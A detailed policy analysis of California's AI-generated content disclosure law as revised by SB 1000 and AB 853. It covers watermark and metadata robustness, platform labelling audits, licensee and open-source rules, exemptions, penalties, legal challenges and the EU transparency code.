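|---|---|---|
| A platform recompresses the picture | Usually lost or no longer matches | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
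| Someone crops most of the picture away | No longer matches, unless the editing software signs a new record | May become undetectable |

### What combining the two gains

Providers can use both methods, and one mark may survive when the other is lost. Suppose the attached record survives 20% of the time and the watermark 70%. If the failures are independent, at least one mark survives in 1 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 76% of cases. If the watermark survives whenever the record does, the total stays at the watermark's 70%.

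A watermark that leads to a stored copy of the C2PA record can give the viewer far more information than its own short code, and this extra information is often the bigger gain.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints* tested watermarks combined with fingerprints for cases where the attached record has been lost. On the same altered images, at least one of the two methods worked for 69% of copies, so nearly a third could not be linked back to their record. Fingerprints recovered more audio, while watermarks recovered more video. The benchmark covered only openly available methods, and proprietary ones such as SynthID may do better.

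Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprinting. Adding a watermark changed one standard type of fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their unmarked originals. A provider can probably avoid this by registering the fingerprint of the watermarked version.

Fingerprinting also needs a very low false-match rate. Even at one false match per ten million comparisons, a registry of a million pictures would return a wrong match in about one of every ten searches. At that false-match rate, the best fingerprinting method in the benchmark found 75.5% of altered images, and the best one whose licence freely allows commercial use found 65.0%.

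### False alarms and contradictory answers

A detector can also report a watermark that isn't there. In the same benchmark, the error-correcting detectors for TrustMark, an open watermarking method, reported a mark in between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. The remedy is to look for the specific code the provider would have used, instead of accepting any code. The type of computer can also affect the result, because differences in colour conversion changed some of the watermark bits the software read.

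Checking for many watermarks at once makes false alarms more likely. In September 2026, C2PA's list of approved methods for recovering lost records included 44 watermarks. If a platform ran a detector for each watermark, and each detector had a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, a genuine photograph would have about a 4% chance of setting off at least one.

Some wrong answers come from the software that reports the result. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot Gemini about a doctored picture of a woman crying, which the White House had posted. Gemini first said that someone had altered the picture with Google's AI, then that it was authentic, and in a third test that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that Gemini confused results within a single chat. But in a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources,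 Gemini recognised all five Google images after the visible watermark had been removed. Five images are too few to show that the problem is rare, but the result suggests that the invisible mark can be sound even when the chatbot reports it wrongly.

Hidden marks can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes AI-generated pictures that carry both a valid signed record with no mention of AI and a watermark identifying them as AI-generated. According to the paper, no known system in use compared the two. The paper's own check, which does compare them, classified all 3,500 test images correctly. Those images were made under controlled conditions with a single watermark, so real pictures would probably be harder to classify. The Act does not require anyone to make the comparison.

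### What platforms did with marked posts

In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated pictures or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

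Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 pictures and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 pictures, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

When a label is missing, these audits can't show whether the generator added no mark, the upload destroyed it, or the platform ignored it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes used it internally without showing it to users.

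Some of the failures came from incompatible formats. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content in the March audit. Instagram recognised some Meta AI pictures that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta identified its pictures as AI-generated in a standard metadata field but not with a C2PA record. This is good evidence for Senator Becker's argument that a mark can follow a published standard and still not reach viewers on another company's platform.

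The audits probably overstate how much AI content platforms label in general, because Indicator chose generators from large companies that had promised to mark their output. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, instead looked at what people had posted. In its 2025 study of search results, only about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery had an AI label. On Instagram 23% did, but the study found only 13 posts with AI imagery there, so that percentage is very rough.

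Platforms also label pictures that users consider genuine. In September 2026, gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* described complaints that Instagram had put an "AI Content" label on photographs after minor edits, such as removing the background in Canva, a design program. Some of these labels may be less wrong than they seem, because SB 1000 exempts removing background noise from audio but not removing the background of a picture. If a generative AI system made the edit, its provider would have to mark the result.

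All of these studies measured voluntary labelling. The Act's platform duties start on January 1, 2027, so no one can yet say how well platforms will comply. Even a sharp improvement in 2027 would be hard to credit to California alone, since most platforms were already improving and the European rules now also apply. The fairest test would be to repeat the March audit and also record whether each file still had a readable mark after upload, which would show whether a missing label was due to the mark being lost or the platform ignoring it.

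In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also called on the company to show details of where media came from, at scale and based on provenance standards. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported in November that X was testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated. Tags based only on a post's appearance would not satisfy the Act, which requires large platforms to look for provenance data.

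### The checking tools after August 2

When a platform shows nothing, viewers can also check for a mark with the provider's tool. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for the tools of 13 companies whose estimated traffic exceeded SB 942's threshold. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified all the pictures from its own company's generator. The two organisations ran 243 tests in total.

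Indicator described the seven missing tools as an apparent breach of current obligations. That is plausible, but the count doesn't prove seven violations, because a provider could argue that it was relying on someone else's tool. SB 942 arguably allowed this, and SB 1000 now expressly permits it. When a reporter asked Meta and Google on August 3 whether they were complying, neither replied, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

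A company's tool may not cover everything the Act requires. Over the summer, OpenAI's tool accepted still images and audio but not video, according to EBU Spotlight. The Act also covers video, so this was a gap for any OpenAI video generator open to the public. Meta's tool accepted videos of up to 50 MB, and TikTok's accepted images of up to 20 MB. The Act has no rule on file sizes, but a low limit could exclude long or high-quality videos.

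Google and OpenAI both use the SynthID watermark, but they don't share a tool for detecting it. In July, Lead Stories found that Gemini recognised only Google's content, and that people had to use OpenAI's own tool to check pictures made with ChatGPT. If the shop owner who doubted the picture of her street had tried only Gemini, she could have got a negative result even if the picture had an intact SynthID watermark. SB 1000 still allows single-company tools like these.

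### Whether viewers look

Disclosures that do appear are often in places where few people will see them. In The Washington Post's test, only YouTube gave any sign that the Sora video wasn't real. It put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which viewers have to click to open. AI Forensics found that TikTok users' own disclosures were often buried in long lists of hashtags.

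Viewers can see hidden data only when a platform or a checking tool displays it. Senator Becker compared provenance data to a "nutrition list" at a news conference in August, Piedmont Exedra reported, but shoppers can read the list on a food packet without any equipment.

How many people look is the least certain part of the chain. Uravation's 31,734 results show that some people check pictures, but not how many others saw the same pictures without checking. How many people will see the platforms' notices from 2027 depends heavily on design choices the platforms have yet to make.

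### How the losses add up

The chance that a viewer learns where a picture came from is roughly the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose people post 1,000 AI-generated pictures, and each picture has one viewer. The rates below are made up, and each applies only to the pictures that passed the previous step.

| Step | Illustrative success rate | Pictures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The provider adds a mark | 90% | 900 |
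| The mark survives editing and upload | 70% | 630 |
| The platform reads it and shows a notice | 70% | 441 |
| The viewer notices | 30% | 132 |

Three of the four rates are fairly high, but only about 13% of viewers learn that the picture is AI-generated. Even if every step worked 90% of the time, only about 66% would.

In this example, improving the weakest step would help the most. If every provider added a mark, the number of informed viewers would rise from 132 to 147. If platforms made the notice prominent enough for 60% of people to notice it, the number would double to about 265.

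The audit results cover more than one row of this table. LinkedIn labelled 67% of test posts in March, and that figure already reflects any losses from marks that generators never added or that uploads destroyed. Multiplying it by the share of generators that add marks would count some of those losses twice.

The calculation is also too optimistic for deliberate fakes. The man who declined a visible label for his flooded street picture could also have chosen a generator that adds no hidden mark, which would make the success rate zero. The Act is likely to work better for pictures that people share carelessly than for those they share to deceive.

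### "Extraordinarily difficult to remove"

SB 1000 requires the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. A signed record in the metadata does not meet that standard on its own, because people can remove it. TechInformed reported that C2PA acknowledges this in its own explainer.

A watermark comes closer to being "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, but Meta's losses after cropping are hard to reconcile with that standard. The Act lists cropping and resizing as minor modifications, so legislators evidently saw them as ordinary edits. SB 1000's opening findings, reproduced by CalMatters, also call for provenance information that is "resilient to common transformations to the extent technically feasible over time". Meta could fairly respond that cropping out more than half of a picture isn't a minor change.

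The feasibility limit probably excuses a provider whose mark fails against a skilled attacker, but it gives less protection to one that attaches only metadata to its pictures. OpenAI and TikTok already combine C2PA records with invisible watermarks, so other large image providers would struggle to argue that doing both is technically impossible. The words "over time" also suggest that providers may have to improve their marks as better methods appear. That resembles the moving target Dean Ball criticised in AB 3211, although the Act does not explicitly require the best available watermark.

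Neither SB 942 nor SB 1000 sets a test or a minimum survival rate, so a court would have to decide how many lost marks are too many. The Act also sets no limit on false alarms. A provider could make its detector more sensitive to find more damaged watermarks, but the detector would then flag more genuine photographs. With too many false alarms, the tool would no longer let people "assess" whether the provider's system made a picture, as the Act requires.

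## Who must comply and how the Act is enforced

Until September 30, 2026, the Act applied only to makers of AI systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. This threshold, set by SB 942, exempted most people who built image generators. SB 1000 removed it, so a student who puts a small image generator online now has the same duties as Google and faces the same penalties.

### Why SB 1000 removed the user threshold

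According to the California Legislature's April 2026 analysis, the change in SB 1000 was meant to reach "those who download and modify open-source systems". Suppose a large company lets anyone download an image model that marks its pictures. A programmer removes the marking step and offers the altered version on a website with 50,000 users a month. SB 942 did not apply to her because her site had too few users. Under SB 1000 she is a covered provider because she "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system that the public in California can use.

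The change does not apply to people who alter a model only for their own use. The man who faked the picture of the flooded street could run an altered model on his own computer without becoming a covered provider, because the public can't use his copy. But he may find it harder to get a ready-made generator that adds no mark, at least from a provider that obeys California law.

The old threshold was also hard to apply. SB 942 did not specify whether the million users had to be in California, or for how many months a system had to exceed that number. When Indicator and WITNESS looked in August for companies that lacked checking tools, they had to estimate each company's traffic. The Attorney General no longer has to prove how many people use a system before suing its maker.

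CITED and the Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomed the wider coverage. The California Legislature's analyses record no objection from the organisations they quote, but none of these organisations mainly represented hobbyists or small start-ups.

### Whether compliance is cheap for small developers

Senator Becker justified the change in a statement printed in the California Legislature's April analysis, arguing that today's provenance standards are cheap to adopt compared with developing a model. He gave no figures there, but the claim is plausible for a company that trains its own image model, since training usually costs far more than adding software to sign and watermark the results. The comparison doesn't fit the people the legislature most wanted to reach. Someone who modifies a free model may spend very little on development, so complying with the Act could be the most expensive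 part of the project.

Small developers came under the Act just as SB 1000 dropped the word "reasonable", which removed any allowance for cost. They may still be able to afford the hidden mark, because open watermarking methods such as TrustMark already exist, but if they can't, the expense doesn't excuse them.

The checking tool is a bigger burden than the mark, because someone has to keep it running, free of charge, for as long as the AI system is available. Small developers will probably rely on SB 1000's new option to direct users to someone else's tool. However, people must be able to reach that tool through the AI system's interface, and a developer who publishes only model weights has no interface. Such a developer could link to the tool from the download page, but the Act does not specify whether that is enough.

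The wording also covers some people whose AI systems make no pictures. A hobbyist whose chatbot writes only poems has nothing to mark, but the section on checking tools applies to every covered provider, so read literally, it requires her to offer a tool that checks whether her chatbot made a picture. A prosecutor is unlikely to sue over this, but before the threshold was removed, only large companies with lawyers faced the question.

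Small developers also had much less time to prepare. Large providers had almost two years between the enactment of SB 942 and the start of their duties. SB 1000 took effect the day Governor Newsom signed it, less than five weeks after the legislature passed the final version.

Becker had a good reason to include modified models, since a threshold of a million users made the Act easy to avoid. But a grace period for small developers would have done the public little harm. The Act now has no size threshold, so much of Dean Ball's criticism of AB 3211, which had none either, also applies to the Act.

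Removing the threshold also widens AB 853's ban on knowingly hosting AI systems that don't add the Act's disclosures, which starts on January 1, 2027, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. Hosts can no longer easily argue that small developers' models are exempt, so they may ask everyone who uploads an image model to confirm that it adds a mark.

### When a licensee removes the mark

Many businesses license AI systems from the companies that made them. A greeting-card company, for example, might license an image generator, run it on its own computers and switch off the hidden mark. The Act calls such a business a third-party licensee. The legislature changed its mind several times about what the provider should do in such cases.

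| Version | Provider's time limit after learning of the change | What the provider must do | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | 96 hours | Revoke the licence | Stop using the system |
| SB 1000, February and March drafts | 48 hours | Revoke the licence | Stop using the system |
| SB 1000, June draft | 72 hours | Terminate the licensee's permission to use the system | Stop using the system, including copies and modified versions |
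| SB 1000 as enacted | 72 hours | Terminate the permission or send the licensee a notice | After a notice, fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours |

SB 942 also required the provider to make licensees agree by contract to keep the system able to add a hidden mark. The enacted SB 1000 drops this requirement and only requires the provider to tell new licensees about their obligations under the Act.

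Suppose the provider learns at 9 a.m. on a Thursday that the greeting-card company has switched off the mark. The Act sets the deadline in hours, so weekends count. SB 942 would have given the provider until 9 a.m. on Monday to revoke the licence. The February draft would have given it until 9 a.m. on Saturday, even if the card company had made an honest mistake.

Under the enacted law, the provider has until 9 a.m. on Sunday to terminate the card company's permission or send it a notice. If the provider sends the notice at the last minute, the company has until 9 a.m. the next Thursday, a week after the discovery, to restore the mark or stop using the system and any copies, and to report back. If the company does not report, or admits that it did neither, the provider must report the company to the Attorney General. The Act sets no time limit for that report.

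This is better for a company that can restore the mark in an afternoon, but in this example, unmarked greeting cards could keep appearing for three days longer than under SB 942.

The enacted text is oddly weak if the provider terminates the license, because the duties to stop using the system and report back apply only to a licensee that receives a notice. The June draft required a terminated licensee to stop, but the final version does not. If the card company keeps using its copy after termination, the provider may have to rely on contract or copyright law to stop it.

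The 72 hours begin only when the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system. Since June the bill has also included a provision that providers do not have to monitor or investigate licensees. This protects developers who can't know what thousands of anonymous users do with a downloaded model. It also gives large providers little reason to check for changes, because they have to act only on those they know about.

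#### TechNet's request for a business exemption

TechNet asked for "a clear exemption for business-to-business uses" in a letter that the California Legislature quoted in June. TechNet argued that without the exemption, a provider could be liable for content made by its customers' customers, even though the provider had "no knowledge of, control over, or intent regarding the specific content produced". The legislature did not add the exemption.

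TechNet somewhat overstated the risk, because the Act penalises a missing mark, not what a picture shows. If business customers reach an image generator through the provider's servers, the provider can mark everything, whether or not it knows what they are making. TechNet's argument is stronger when a customer runs its own copy. The Act requires marks in content made by "the covered provider's GenAI system", which could be read to include a copy the customer has altered. The separate rules for licensees suggest the legislature did not intend this, but the Act does not expressly protect the provider.

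A complete exemption would have left a large gap, because advertising agencies, publishers and shops make many of the pictures the public sees, and much of their software comes from AI companies that sell to businesses. A narrower exemption for customers who disable the mark without the provider's knowledge would have addressed TechNet's main concern.

TechNet also complained that the June draft made model developers police their licensees. The August amendments partly addressed this by directly requiring licensees that receive a notice to fix the system or stop using it.

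### The objection from open source developers

The June draft caused a dispute over models that anyone may download and reuse. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, formed a coalition with Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. The coalition pointed out that open source licences are normally permanent and irrevocable, so that programmers can build on each other's work without fear of losing it. A developer who had used such a licence could not easily terminate it if someone removed a watermark.

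Bradley Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected this argument. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that promotes free software, he argued that none of the widely used generative AI systems were truly free software. That may be right about systems such as ChatGPT, but developers who publish model weights under open source licences face the problem the coalition described, even if they keep other parts of their systems secret.

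He also pointed out that simple licences such as the MIT licence let distributors add their own terms, so a company could add one about complying with the Act. This would work for new releases but not for copies people already hold under the ordinary licence.

His third argument concerned the GNU General Public License, or GPL, which requires people who distribute modified software to share it on the same terms. The license ends automatically if someone breaks its rules. If another legal duty makes compliance with the GPL impossible, the distributor must stop distributing the software. This avoids a contradiction between the GPL and the Act, but it doesn't help someone who wants to publish a model.

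On July 3, Kühn noted that GitHub had not named any AI system whose distribution SB 942's existing revocation rule had prevented. This was weak evidence that the rule was harmless, because the rule did not apply until August 2.

WITNESS found Kühn's analysis persuasive and asked Becker on August 17 to keep compulsory termination. It argued that termination was "the only tool available" to stop a licensee that had removed the mark. The coalition answered that the Act already covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. With the user threshold gone, that was mostly true of licensees that offer an altered system to the public. But WITNESS was right about businesses like the greeting-card company, which is not a covered provider because it keeps its altered system to itself.

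Four days after WITNESS's letter, the legislature made terminating a licence optional. A legislative analysis reproduced by CalMatters describes the new "notice-and-cure" rule as a response to common digital licensing practices. The result is close to the coalition's proposal to follow a European code of practice, under which developers of open models can simply inform users in the documentation. California's law still requires an individual notice if the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the mark, but the developer no longer has to revoke an irrevocable licence.

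### Films, streaming and video games

SB 942 exempted products that provided "exclusively non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie, or interactive experiences". According to the California Legislature's June analysis, the exemption was meant to address concerns from the video game industry, although its wording also covered film and television.

Becker first tried to narrow SB 942's exemption in February 2026. His draft exempted only video game systems that could not produce highly realistic pictures or videos, and in March he added a test of whether a reasonable person could confuse those pictures or videos with reality. The June draft, which followed negotiations with the industry and the Assembly's privacy committee, left SB 942's exemption unchanged. On August 21, the legislature limited the exemption to "exclusively non-user-generated videogames", with no test of realism.

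CITED had praised the earlier drafts for removing the vague phrase "interactive experiences", so the August amendment gave CITED part of what it wanted. Under the old wording, the operator of almost any AI-powered museum display or virtual tour could have claimed the exemption.

The change probably affects film studios less than it appears to. A studio that uses its own AI software to make a flood scene is not a covered provider unless it also lets the public use the software. A streaming service that shows the film has not necessarily produced an AI system. The change matters more if the service offers its own AI feature, such as one that generates a personalised trailer for each viewer. The service could have argued that SB 942 exempted such trailers because the viewer did not make them.

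The word "exclusively" also limits the exemption for games. A game that uses AI to generate its own landscapes can qualify, but one that also lets players create pictures by typing descriptions probably can't. An exempt game may still produce realistic scenes, and a player could post a recording of one as news footage without any hidden mark. The February and March drafts would have prevented this, but they would also have required game makers to judge when their graphics were too realistic.

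### Assistive technology

The February draft also proposed a permanent exemption for some accessibility products, provided they prevented people from downloading or storing their output as far as technically feasible. Becker removed this exemption in March, and Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, objected to the result in a letter on June 9.

The group was particularly concerned about people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or cerebral palsy who speak through AI voice tools. They choose the words themselves, so a mark would wrongly suggest that their speech was synthetic. It could also reveal that they had a disability. The group suggested exempting audio-based assistive technology from the bill.

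Becker worried that dishonest companies would claim such an exemption to avoid marking their output. The June draft instead required the hidden mark to indicate whether the AI system was designed mainly as assistive technology. This could help explain why a person's speech carried an AI mark. But it made the privacy problem worse, because anyone who read the mark could infer that the speaker was disabled.

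In August, the legislature exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology from the whole Act until January 1, 2029. It also prohibited providers from falsely claiming that a system fits this description, and set the penalty at ten times the usual amount. This addressed Becker's concern about dishonest companies much more directly than the June draft had.

The privacy problem will arise again in 2029. Suppose a woman with ALS uses an AI voice that year to record a speech to her city council, then posts it online. The recording's hidden mark will have to show that the voice came from assistive technology. She could argue that this detail is personal information when people know who is speaking, so a checking tool must not display it without her consent. But the detail also describes the type of system used, which the tool normally has to show, and the Act doesn't resolve this conflict.

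Before 2029, a voice tool is exempt from marking a user's speech only if it was designed mainly for people with disabilities. An ordinary voice-cloning service must still mark the speech of a user with a disability, even if she chose it because it sounds more like her old voice.

### Penalties and who can sue

A violator of the Act owes a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel (a county's chief lawyer) can sue to collect it and, if they win, recover reasonable legal costs. The Act does not let private people sue, so the shop owner who wants to check the picture of her street can complain to the Attorney General about a missing tool but can't claim the penalty herself. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the session, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 1119, on companion chatbots,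 was the only one of the session's AI and privacy bills to create a new private right to sue.

Each day that a covered provider, large online platform or maker of capture devices is in violation counts as a separate violation. The table shows how this adds up over 30 days if each kind of breach counts once a day.

| Breach lasting 30 days | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A provider adds no hidden marks | 30 × $5,000 | $150,000 |
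| A provider falsely claims that its system is mainly assistive technology | 30 × $50,000 | $1,500,000 |
| A provider makes the false claim and also adds no marks | 30 × $55,000 | $1,650,000 |
| A hosting platform knowingly offers a model that adds no marks | The daily rule does not name hosts | At least $5,000 |

The Act leaves unclear whether a provider can commit more than one violation a day. If a generator produces 10,000 unmarked pictures in a 30-day month, a prosecutor might argue that each picture is a separate violation, which would bring the penalty to $50 million. The provider would reply that penalties under the Act are counted by the day, so it owes $150,000. The law firm Pillsbury describes the penalty as $5,000 "per violation per day", which leaves open what counts as a single violation.

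On the lower reading, the penalty is a weak deterrent for a large company. A full year without marks would cost $1,825,000, probably less than some companies would spend to redesign a popular product. For the student with a small image generator, $150,000 could be ruinous. The Act sets the penalty at $5,000 rather than up to $5,000, so a court has little obvious room to reduce it for her.

GenAI hosting platforms can owe penalties because the Act applies to any "violator", but the rule that counts each day as a separate violation does not cover them. A platform that knowingly offers an unmarked model for a month might therefore owe $5,000, while the model's maker owes $150,000. A court could instead count each model or each download as a separate violation. The daily rule also does not cover third-party licensees, so a licensee such as a greeting-card company might owe only $5,000 for ignoring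 a notice for a month.

SB 1000 also removed a more useful remedy against licensees. Under the earlier rules, as TechInformed described them in August, government lawyers could ask a court to order a licensee to stop using an AI system after the provider had revoked its licence. They may now have to use another law to get such an order.

The $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming to be assistive technology expires on January 1, 2029, but the ban on such claims remains. The section that sets the ordinary $5,000 penalty expressly excludes these claims, so from 2029 there will be no penalty for breaking the ban unless the legislature amends the Act first. A provider that repeats the claim in its hidden marks could probably still owe $5,000 a day for inaccurate marks.

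The legislature's two appropriations committees described the likely costs differently. In April, the Senate committee warned that covering more providers might lead to more court cases, at an unknown cost, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The Assembly committee expected only potential minor enforcement costs for the Department of Justice, but that was before the August amendments required the Attorney General to set up a way to receive reports about licensees.

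### Suits over conduct that SB 1000 made lawful

SB 942's original duties applied for 59 days, and some of what they required is no longer compulsory. SB 1000 therefore ends any suit filed under the Act's ordinary penalty section before September 30, 2026, if the alleged conduct would not violate the revised Act.

Suppose a city attorney had sued an image company in early September for not offering users a visible label and for not adding a hidden mark to its AI-generated pictures. The claim about the label could not continue, because SB 1000 removed the duty to offer one, but the claim about the hidden mark could, because the revised Act still requires it.

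A provider that relied on another company's checking tool in August might have broken SB 942. SB 1000 allows providers to rely on an outside tool if it meets several conditions, so a court would have to decide whether the tool used in August met them.

The clause covers only suits filed before SB 1000 took effect, so it does not address a suit filed in October over a missing visible label in August. A court would probably reject that suit too, because it would make little sense to reward a prosecutor for waiting. The clause also does not make small providers liable for the past. The student with the image generator had no duties before September 30, so she is not liable for pictures her system made earlier.

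### Court challenges and federal pressure

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have sued to enforce the Act or to have challenged it in court. California sued OpenAI in November, but over a different matter. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces the suit, which accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

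A company might challenge the Act with arguments already used against other California laws. The social media company X sued over AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content. According to Pillsbury, a federal court struck down significant parts of that law in 2025 because they conflicted with federal law. X had also argued that the law violated the First Amendment.

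California has so far had more success defending a law that requires AI companies to disclose what they trained their models on. A district court refused xAI's request to block that law while the case continues, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to uphold the decision. The state argues that transparency is an important governmental interest, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

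The Act's duties for AI providers resemble those in the training-data law, because both require a company to disclose facts about its own product. The platform duties that begin in 2027 are probably more vulnerable to a court challenge. They require a website to display information about other people's posts, as AB 2655 did, although the website only has to report data it finds and does not have to judge or remove anything. If a court struck down the platform duties, the rest of AB 853 could survive, because the bill has a severability clause.

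The federal government has also put pressure on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify state laws that obstruct AI innovation or conflict with federal policy, and to challenge them, including in court. Pillsbury notes that the order mentions state measures on algorithmic discrimination, which the Act does not cover. The order does not by itself invalidate any state law.

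WilmerHale reported that in late September 2026, while Newsom was deciding which of the year's AI bills to sign, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach based on industry self-regulation. Congress could override the Act by making such an approach federal law, but AI providers have to comply with California's rules until it does or a court intervenes.

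## Why the legislature kept revising the Act

Newsom signed SB 942 in September 2024, and by the end of September 2026 he had signed three more bills that changed the Act. The people involved have given at least five explanations for the revisions. More than one may be right, but each predicts a different pattern of changes.

| Explanation | Who has offered it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature followed a plan | The Assembly's privacy committee | Each bill adds a step and leaves the earlier ones alone |
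| Technology moved on | Senator Becker and Governor Newsom | Most changes concern technical rules |
| Companies objected | The legislature's analysts, who refer to "stakeholder concerns" | Duties become narrower, later or easier |
| California wanted to match Europe | Becker | Rules and dates move towards the European Union's |
| The first two bills needed repairs | The legislature's analysts, who call SB 1000 a clean-up | Changes settle unclear wording and conflicts between SB 942 and AB 853 |

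The reasons people give in public are evidence of why the legislature revised the Act, but a senator who drops a duty because companies dislike it may prefer to cite technical reasons. Comparing the stated reasons with the changes themselves is therefore useful.

### A three-step plan

SB 942 carried out the first step of the Assembly committee's plan, which was to label AI content. AB 853 carried out the other two, labelling real content and showing the labels online, so the plan explains AB 853's new duties well.

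The plan may be partly hindsight, though. AB 3211 would have taken all three steps in 2024, and they ended up in separate bills partly because it died in the Senate. The dates also don't follow the plan's order, since platforms must start displaying provenance data a year before new cameras have to add it.

SB 1000 rewrites the plan's first step and adds no new one, so the plan does not explain the bill. In the California Legislature's June 2026 analysis, the committee's staff described the plan but did not use it to explain SB 1000, which they presented as an update "to reflect stakeholder feedback".

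### Newer technology

Becker argued that SB 942 no longer described the leading marking methods accurately. Newsom's office gave a similar reason when he signed SB 1000, describing the bill as strengthening the Act "to address evolving technology" (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). This fits the new definition of provenance data, which can cover a record stored on a server.

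The Assembly committee's view of watermarking had hardly changed. Its staff described the technology as "in its infancy" in June 2024 and used the same phrase two years later. They may have reused old text, but the repetition suggests that technical progress did not persuade the committee to support revising the Act.

Becker said that the leading methods had developed and that others were still immature, so he could cite technology to justify both stricter and looser rules. SB 1000 is stricter in requiring marks to resist tampering as well as removal, but looser in letting a provider leave out a mark where adding one isn't technically feasible.

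Becker also linked removing the user threshold to technology, because he considered current standards cheap to adopt. But the legislature's April analysis justified the change mainly as a way to cover people who modify open-source systems, which critics of AB 3211 were already discussing in 2024. New technology is an even weaker explanation for the rules on licensees, video games and pending lawsuits.

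### What companies asked for

Company objections explain most of the cuts to AB 853 in September 2025. In the final bill, trade associations got close to what they had asked for on timing, technical limits and the stripping of data. AB 2713 followed a complaint from copyright owners, and SB 1000's softer rule on licences followed a campaign by GitHub and other companies.

Companies' role in ending the visible-label option is less certain. TechNet called visible labelling "unfeasible" in its letter on the June draft, but Becker had already proposed removing the option when he introduced the bill in February, according to the bill versions on CalMatters. Companies may have asked for the removal privately. The legislature's analysts wrote that SB 1000 came out of "many stakeholder conversations" but did not name the participants.

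TechNet had led the opposition to SB 942, but by June 2026 it was urging the legislature to update the law before August 2 and calling the changes "vital". A trade association is unlikely to rush a bill that it expects to hurt its members overall.

Still, companies lost on several points. The legislature refused the exemption TechNet requested for sales to businesses and kept the strict limits on data from checking tools. It also shortened the deadline for dealing with a licensee that removes marks, and ended the exemption for films, television and streaming.

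The most obvious problem for this explanation is that removing the user threshold brought far more companies under the Act. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies with more than a million users lost nothing by the change, and some of their smaller competitors now have the same costs. Large companies may have wanted the change for that reason, though no published document shows that they asked for it.

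"Stakeholders" also included non-industry groups such as Disability Rights California, which wanted an exemption for AI voice tools. In August the legislature exempted assistive technology until 2029.

### Europe's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to put machine-readable marks in the output so that software can detect that it was artificially generated or manipulated. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Providers may take account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article exempts AI that only assists with standard editing.

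The EU AI Act makes deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems, responsible for most visible labels. Article 50(4) requires them to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. A newspaper that publishes a realistic AI-generated picture of a flooded street may therefore need to label it in Europe, but California's Act requires nothing of the newspaper.

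#### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act does not prescribe marking methods, so the European Commission organised a voluntary code to help companies comply. Six independent experts led the drafting from September 2025, with more than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments, according to the Commission's explanatory page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published the finished code on June 10, 2026.

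Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is based on the view that no single method currently meets all four requirements. Signatories must therefore normally mark images, video and audio with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text needs no mark. A company can use a different method, or only one, if it can prove that the result is at least as good.

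California's Act leaves a court to decide whether metadata alone is durable enough. The code answers that question much more clearly.

The code also addresses a problem that SB 1000 left open. Someone who doubts that a picture is real may still have to guess which company's detector to use. Providers that sign the code must make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027, according to IPTC (2026). One way is to adopt a shared standard that sends each query to the right detector, and another is to put a readable marker in the file that shows which detector to use.

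The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the European code by the end of July. These companies will probably not build a separate marking system for California, so the code may affect the pictures that Californians see at least as much as SB 1000's wording does.

#### Who influenced whom

In Senator Josh Becker's August announcement, Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, three chairs of the working group on marking, credited California's law with an "instrumental role in helping us define and negotiate the rules". Becker's office adds that he worked with officials helping to develop the code and with Clara Chappaz, the French ambassador for digital affairs.

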